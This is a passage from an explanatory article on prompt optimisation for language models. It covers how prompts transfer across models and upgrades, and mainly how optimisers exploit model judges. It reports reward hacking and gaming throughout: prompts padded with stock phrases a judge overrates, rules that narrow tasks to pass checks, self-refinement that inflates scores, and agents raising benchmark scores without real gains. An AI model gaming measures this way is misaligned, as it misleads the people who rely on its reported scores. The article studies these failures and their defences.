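In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on seven others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

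A large gain on the original model was a poor predictor of gains on other models. The prompt with the largest gain was optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and it lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it did better than the prompts optimised for DeepSeek.

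Optimised prompts transferred less well in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which exchanged system prompts between 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, models were 1.4% less accurate with another model's optimised prompt than with their own ordinary prompt. The paper's explanation is that a prompt adapted to one model's mistakes doesn't generally correct another's.

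Using an optimised prompt on a different model can lower scores by much more than optimisation raises them. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with its own optimised prompt but fell to 23.6 with one tuned for Gemini, because the model missed most of the errors. In *APO-DD* (2026), some systems optimised for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the unoptimised starting prompts.

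Partial transfer is also common. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and moved them to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Most still beat the starting prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applied removal tests to prompts containing worked examples, then swapped the shortened prompts among six models. Most still worked, but one from Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models.

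Prompts that mainly spell out a request may transfer better than those that correct a model's habits. BPO's rewriter improved several target models' responses, and *ConceptMix++* (2025) found that optimised image prompts usually beat the originals on other image models too.

The most common model change in practice is an upgrade within one family. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports a small test of this on a single reasoning task. Prompts trained for the smaller "Flash" model raised the stronger "Pro" model's accuracy from 72.5% to 80%, which counts as successful transfer. But Flash scored 91% with the same method, so a user who upgraded to Pro and kept the prompts would have lost 11 points. A user considering an upgrade should therefore compare the new model using the old prompts with the current system, as well as with the new model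 without those prompts.

### Upkeep

Users of hosted models can't avoid these changes for long. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that providers' retirement of old models has forced a migration roughly every 12 months. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers also update hosted models, sometimes without explicitly listing the changes.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe testing their company's search tool, which turns questions into database queries, on newer models. Its hand-written prompts passed all the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some decline was likely, since the developers had refined the prompts until they passed on the old model. One cause was that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, it no longer sorted results by date when asked about a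 trend "over time". More explicit prompts restored the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

The company now keeps 110 questions drawn from customers' work for testing new models. Its developers run them on each new model, revise the prompts behind any failures and repeat until every question passes. They then run the older *regression tests*, which check that existing functions still work.

The shop could do the same with saved messages. If a new model mishandles 2% of messages, a random set of 110 has an 89% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 45% for a set of 30. The shop should keep some messages out of the revision process and use them to check for overfitting.

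The tests should also resemble the real work. Lesort and colleagues' prompts, which were optimised on puzzles, produced no statistically significant improvement in average move quality in games against a chess engine.

Regression tests are most useful with a record of what changed. Singhal and colleagues cite a study in which developers left 78% of prompt changes undocumented. For each version, the shop should store the prompt, the exact model, the test results and the reason for each new rule. It should also save the old model's replies to the test messages before the provider shuts that model down, so that it can compare them with the new model's replies.

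If the old prompt does badly on the new model, the shop can run the optimiser again. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) proposes starting from the old prompt, but warns that edits based only on new errors can quickly overwrite instructions that still matter. Its method therefore also gives the optimiser model feedback about what to preserve. The shop should also test the short original prompt, since many of the later rules may correct mistakes the new model doesn't make.

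Putting the shop's policies and the corrections for a model's habits in separate parts of the prompt would make this easier. The returns deadline and the £30 refund rule stay the same whichever model the shop rents, so after each upgrade an employee could run removal tests on the corrections alone.

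## How optimised prompts exploit the judge

A prompt can win a search without being better than its rivals. Its win rate may be high by luck, or it may have a feature that the judge overrates. The measured win rate of prompt $p$ has three parts:

$$s(p)=q(p)+b(p)+\varepsilon(p).$$

Here $q$ is the prompt's long-run win rate under a perfect judge, $b$ is the judge's bias towards the prompt and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The search keeps the prompt with the highest $s$, so it favours prompts with a large $b$ or $\varepsilon$ as well as those with a large $q$.

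### Luck and bias

Suppose the shop has 50 equally good drafts and measures each one's win rate against the same reference prompt. With about 280 comparisons per draft, each win rate has a standard error of 0.03. The highest measured win rate will be about 0.07 too high on average, so if every draft really wins half the time, the top one will appear to win 57% of the time. With four times as many comparisons, all on new messages, this error shrinks to about 0.03.

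Now suppose that ten of the drafts instruct the assistant to open with a sympathetic sentence, and the judge's bias towards such sentences adds 0.05 to their win rates. One of these ten comes top 92% of the time with 280 comparisons per draft, and almost every time with four times as many. The extra comparisons reduce the effect of luck, but also make the search more likely to pick the style the judge overrates.

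If the search also generates new prompts, a style the judge overrates can spread through the whole pool. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, raising a measured score by exploiting faults in the measure.

### Prompts that narrow the task

Singhal and colleagues describe a related fault they call *prompt hacking*, in which an optimised prompt meets the criteria by adding restrictions the task doesn't contain. They saw it most on IFEval-Hard, the set of writing requests with checkable rules. One request was for at least 50 sentences, which TextGrad's prompt changed to exactly 65. Other prompts cut a limit of 300 words to 200, or banned words that the task allowed.

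Asking for more than the criterion requires makes the output more likely to pass. Suppose a model asked for at least 50 sentences writes 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. It falls short about 8% of the time and passes 20 tests in a row only 17% of the time. If the prompt asks for 65 and the spread stays the same, the model passes all 20 tests more than 99% of the time. The criterion sets only a minimum, so it gives the original wording no advantage in the search.

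Whether this does any harm depends on what the user wants. A safety margin is sensible if she wants a long text, but not if she wants the shortest text that meets the rule. Singhal and colleagues argue that these restrictions also make responses worse, but they counted the restrictions and did not measure the quality of the responses.

For the count, GPT-4.1 read each prompt alongside the task's criteria three times and flagged it by majority vote. It was told to look only for restrictions on structure and format, so a prompt that changed the subject of a story would not count.

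| Prompts | Flagged as hacking | Average length compared with original | Flag rate that length alone would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | 12.8% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 26% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 4.7 | 47% |
| TextGrad | 86% | 14.7 | 87% |

GPT-4.1 flagged 12.8% of the original prompts. These had not been optimised, so the rate shows how often it flags ordinary instructions. One original prompt asked for business ideas for developing regions and required the response to be in English. GPT-4.1 flagged the language rule because it wasn't among the criteria. Singhal and colleagues therefore put more trust in the differences between methods than in the rates themselves. The three votes were unanimous for 83% to 91% of optimised prompts, depending on the method, but this shows only that GPT-4.1 was consistent, and no person checked its flags.

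### Do comparisons reduce prompt hacking?

Singhal and colleagues explain PrefPO's lower rate the same way they explain its shorter prompts. Comparisons may encourage more cautious edits, and rewriting only the losing prompt gives restrictions fewer chances to build up.

The experiment can't separate these causes because PrefPO and TextGrad differ in both respects. A direct test would keep PrefPO's loop but replace each comparison with separate scores for the two outputs. If prompt hacking then rose, comparisons would be part of the reason PrefPO has less of it. The paper doesn't include this test and presents its explanation as a hypothesis.

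Length may account for most of the difference. The last column of the table gives the flag rates we would expect if every stretch of text as long as the original prompt had a 12.8% chance of triggering a flag. For a prompt $L$ times the original length, the predicted rate is $1-(1-0.128)^L$. The predictions are close to the actual rates, even though they ignore how each method works. The calculation is rough because it uses average lengths, and it doesn't show whether the flags are correct. But it suggests that TextGrad's prompts are flagged more often because they are longer, in which case comparisons would help only by keeping prompts short.

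Comparisons also do little to discourage narrowing. When the requirement is at least 50 sentences, a judge will correctly prefer a text of 65 sentences to one of 48. PrefPO's judge doesn't see the prompts, so it can't detect that "at least 50" has become "exactly 65".

### Stock phrases and overfitted judges

Wahi's (2026) field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a larger false gain caused by a judge's preference for certain wording. Wahi ran automatic prompt optimisation on systems that review contracts. In one type of task, an AI agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A model judge then checked whether each explanation matched the one a human reviewer had written.

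The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying faulty clauses did not change. The new prompt would have looked like a great success if only the pass rate had been measured.

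The report also describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. Wahi tuned its instructions on 15 directories of code until the judge gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them. With the same instructions, the judge matched the reference score on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15 and the judge rated those the same way again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

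Luck could explain part of the fall. A judge whose true agreement is 52% has about a 3% chance of matching at least 12 of 15 scores. With ten equally good versions of the instructions and independent results, the chance that at least one version matches that many is 23%. The source of the reference scores also changed, because senior engineers scored 15 of the directories and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Some of the new disagreement may therefore be with that model rather than with people.

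Both results come from single runs with one family of models, and the contract suites that graded explanations had fewer than 20 cases each. The results show that these failures happen in real use, but not how often.

### Reward hacking within a conversation

Researchers had already seen scores and quality diverge without any change to a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model to both judge and edit college application essays. In each round, the model scored an essay out of ten, suggested improvements, and then rewrote it. After five rounds on each of 23 essays, human raters scored every version using the same rubric as the judge.

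When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The judge's and human scores kept rising together only on grammar and punctuation. On the other three parts of the rubric, the human scores stopped improving after the first edit or later declined.

The judge's access to earlier rounds seems to have mattered. When GPT-3.5 scored the same essays one at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. This suggests that sharing the same history leads the author and judge to make the same mistakes, although the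 study doesn't show how.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today. The experiment also involved editing a single output, whereas prompt optimisation changes instructions that apply to every later output.

An earlier version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of code, found the same divergence when AI agents repeatedly revised programs to raise a score. On KernelBench, which concerns code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. Prompt optimisation is similar in that a model repeatedly revises a text to satisfy an imperfect measure.

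### Weights, selection and prompts

Another 2026 paper by Wahi, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares how reward hacking differs between training a model's weights, selecting the best of several replies, and revising a prompt.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour it can reach | Training can make very rare behaviour common | Only replies that the fixed model happens to produce | Whatever some prompt can get from the fixed model |
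| Usual budget | Training data, computation and permitted drift | Number of replies drawn per message | Search rounds, edits and prompt length |
| What remains afterwards | A changed model | A scoring and selection rule | A text that applies to every later input |

The paper proves that if one method can reach every output distribution that another can, the judge's worst possible overrating is at least as large for the first method as for the second. Weight training can reach the most behaviour, but this doesn't necessarily make it the most exposed in practice. A method may never find its worst case, and a search over a smaller range may find a serious fault sooner.

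Moving further from the original behaviour isn't always worse either. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the methods choose among three equally good outputs, one of which the judge overrates. The largest gap between measured and true scores is 0.33 for a method that moves far from the starting distribution but away from the overrated output, compared with 0.40 for a method that moves only slightly but towards it.

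A second example has five possible replies and two faulty judges.

| Reply | Initial probability | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average true quality starts at 0.31. Judge A overrates the two rare replies, d and e. If the system draws eight replies and returns the one judge A scores highest, average quality rises to 0.68, because c usually wins. With 1,000 draws, the sample almost always contains e, and quality falls to 0.10. In a stand-in for weight training, which can shift probability freely between replies, quality rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimisation pressure increases. In a stand-in for prompting, which can shift probability in only one fixed pattern, probability can't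 concentrate on e, and quality ends at 0.60.

Judge B instead overrates the most common reply, a. The restricted method now does badly too, with its true quality falling to 0.04 while judge B's average score reaches 0.87. So limiting a system's range of behaviour protects it only if the judge's mistakes lie outside that range.

These results come from mathematics and from arithmetic on invented numbers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports no new experiments with language models, and real prompts may not behave like its stand-in for them. Its evidence about prompts comes mainly from Wahi's own field report, including the case of the stock phrases. The three methods have never been tested there with the same judge and budget, so the paper rightly does not rank them.

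#### Which faults an optimiser finds first

Experimental evidence on which behaviours optimisation can reach comes from training model weights. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on mathematics problems, with a model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes mark answers with no content as correct, including a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

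The researchers predicted which of these faults the model would exploit first. If the model produces $N$ responses per training step, a share $\hat p$ of them contain the pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability $a$, then the pattern earns about

$$N\,\hat p\,a$$

rewards per step at the start. With 256 responses, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three. The model exploited a fault in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest value of this product. The pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only six.

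Lyu and colleagues found that the model produced only 19 such answers on its own in about 175,000 responses, so they first trained it on examples that contained the patterns. Without those examples, the model exploited none of the faults within 300 training steps.

A prompt search may not have this protection. An optimiser model can make a rare pattern common in a single edit by adding the line "Begin every answer with 'Thought process:'". It would still have to propose that edit, which it might do if a critique had praised the phrase. This is an inference from how prompts work, since the experiment changed only weights. Wahi's case fits the inference, because one change to the prompt put the terms the judge favoured into every explanation.

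#### How faults persist and spread

Selecting a reply that exploits a judge's mistake can affect only that one message, but writing the mistake into a shared prompt affects every message until the shop restores the old text.

Combining the methods can also make the exploitation worse. Suppose a prompt raises the share of replies containing a phrase the judge overrates from 2% to 20%. If the system draws eight replies and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that at least one of the eight contains the phrase rises from 15% to 83%. If the shop then trains a model on the chosen replies, the model will also learn to use the phrase, and restoring the old prompt won't remove it.

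### The missing penalty for drift

Prompt search has no automatic counterpart to the KL penalty that weight training usually includes. The penalty discourages behaviour far from the starting model's, though it doesn't identify the judge's mistakes. Some weight training omits it, including the runs by Lyu's team.

A limit on drift also limits how much worse the judge's overrating can get. Let $g$ be the average measured score minus the average true quality, and let $d$ be the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of replies. If the judge's error on individual replies varies within a range of width $M$, then

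$$|g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}|\;\le\; M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

When both scores run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2. A divergence of 0.02 then allows the gap to change by at most 0.2, while a divergence of 0.5 allows a change of 1, the full length of the scale. Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply, so 100 tokens that contribute 0.01 each give a total of 1. The formula therefore rarely gives a useful guarantee for long replies, even in weight training, and the penalty is mainly a practical restraint.

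The nearest equivalent in prompt search would be to subtract a multiple of the same divergence from each prompt's win rate. For a new prompt $p$ and starting prompt $p_0$, it is

$$d(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid p,x)}\big[\log M(y\mid p,x)-\log M(y\mid p_0,x)\big],$$

where $M$ is now the target model, as in earlier formulas. The shop would generate replies with the new prompt and calculate how much less likely each would have been under the old one. This needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide.

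Without them, the shop can run both prompts on the same saved messages and compare the replies on things it can count, such as their length and the share that apologise or offer a refund. If an edit meant to shorten apologies also doubles the number of refund offers, an employee should look into it, no matter how many comparisons the new prompt has won.

A limit on edits is simpler, but it controls how much the prompt's text changes rather than how much behaviour changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* stresses that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may change little. If the limit applies to each round separately, many small edits can also add up.

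Any such restraint blocks useful changes along with harmful ones. A prompt that makes the assistant ask for a photo of damaged goods may have very different effects from the starting prompt and still be what the shop needs.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

Testing on fresh inputs is the best-supported defence against luck. In the example of 50 equally good drafts, the top draft's false lead of 0.07 disappears on average when the shop tests it on messages not used in the search. If the shop uses the new messages to choose among five finalists, the winner's rate will again be too high, by about 0.035, so the final measurement needs another set of messages. The fall from 80% to 51.9% in Wahi's report shows how misleading a small tuning set can be. But new messages don't affect the judge's bias, so the sympathetic drafts would keep their extra 0.05.

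Scoring the final prompts with a different judge can reveal a bias that the two judges don't share. PDO, for example, kept its lead under judges from other companies. The essay experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests a simpler step, using the same model but hiding the history of edits from it. Neither step helps with a bias that both judges have. If one adds 0.05 for sympathy and the other adds 0.03, averaging their scores still adds 0.04. A 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues found that, when training a model's weights, combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

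Human checks have the most direct evidence behind them, since human ratings showed that the essays were getting worse. The shop's employee could compare the old and new prompts' replies to 100 fresh messages without knowing which prompt produced which reply. If the model judge prefers the new prompt 65% of the time over many messages and she prefers it 50% of the time, the 15-point gap is three times the standard error of her figure. People have biases too, so a measure of the task itself is better where one exists. In the contract case, counting correctly identified clauses revealed what the judge's scores had not shown.

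The evidence for limiting edits is weaker. When Singhal and colleagues told the optimiser model to make minimal changes, the share of flagged prompts fell from 37% to 31%. With 148 requests, that difference could easily be chance. The instruction also left more requests unsolved.

Early stopping makes sense if quality peaks before the measured score does, as it did for some of the essays. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the judge's score may still be rising. Stopping at a fixed round can also miss later improvements. PrefPO had solved 78% of requests after five of its 15 rounds and went on to reach 82%, while TextGrad went from 76% to 85%. Singhal's team didn't report hacking round by round, so it isn't known how much of it an earlier stop would have prevented. A safer rule is to save the prompt from each round and choose among them using people's verdicts or a measure of task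 performance.

Reading the prompt takes little time, and it would have caught both the "exactly 65 sentences" rule and the preamble of stock terms. The reader also needs to see the original task, because the sentence rule looks reasonable on its own. For each new rule, she can ask whether the shop would want it if no judge were scoring the replies. There is no good measurement of how often people catch such rules, and long prompts make them easier to miss. Reading is also not enough when the wording looks harmless. An instruction to be sympathetic sounds like good customer service, but only comparing the replies can show whether it helps customers.
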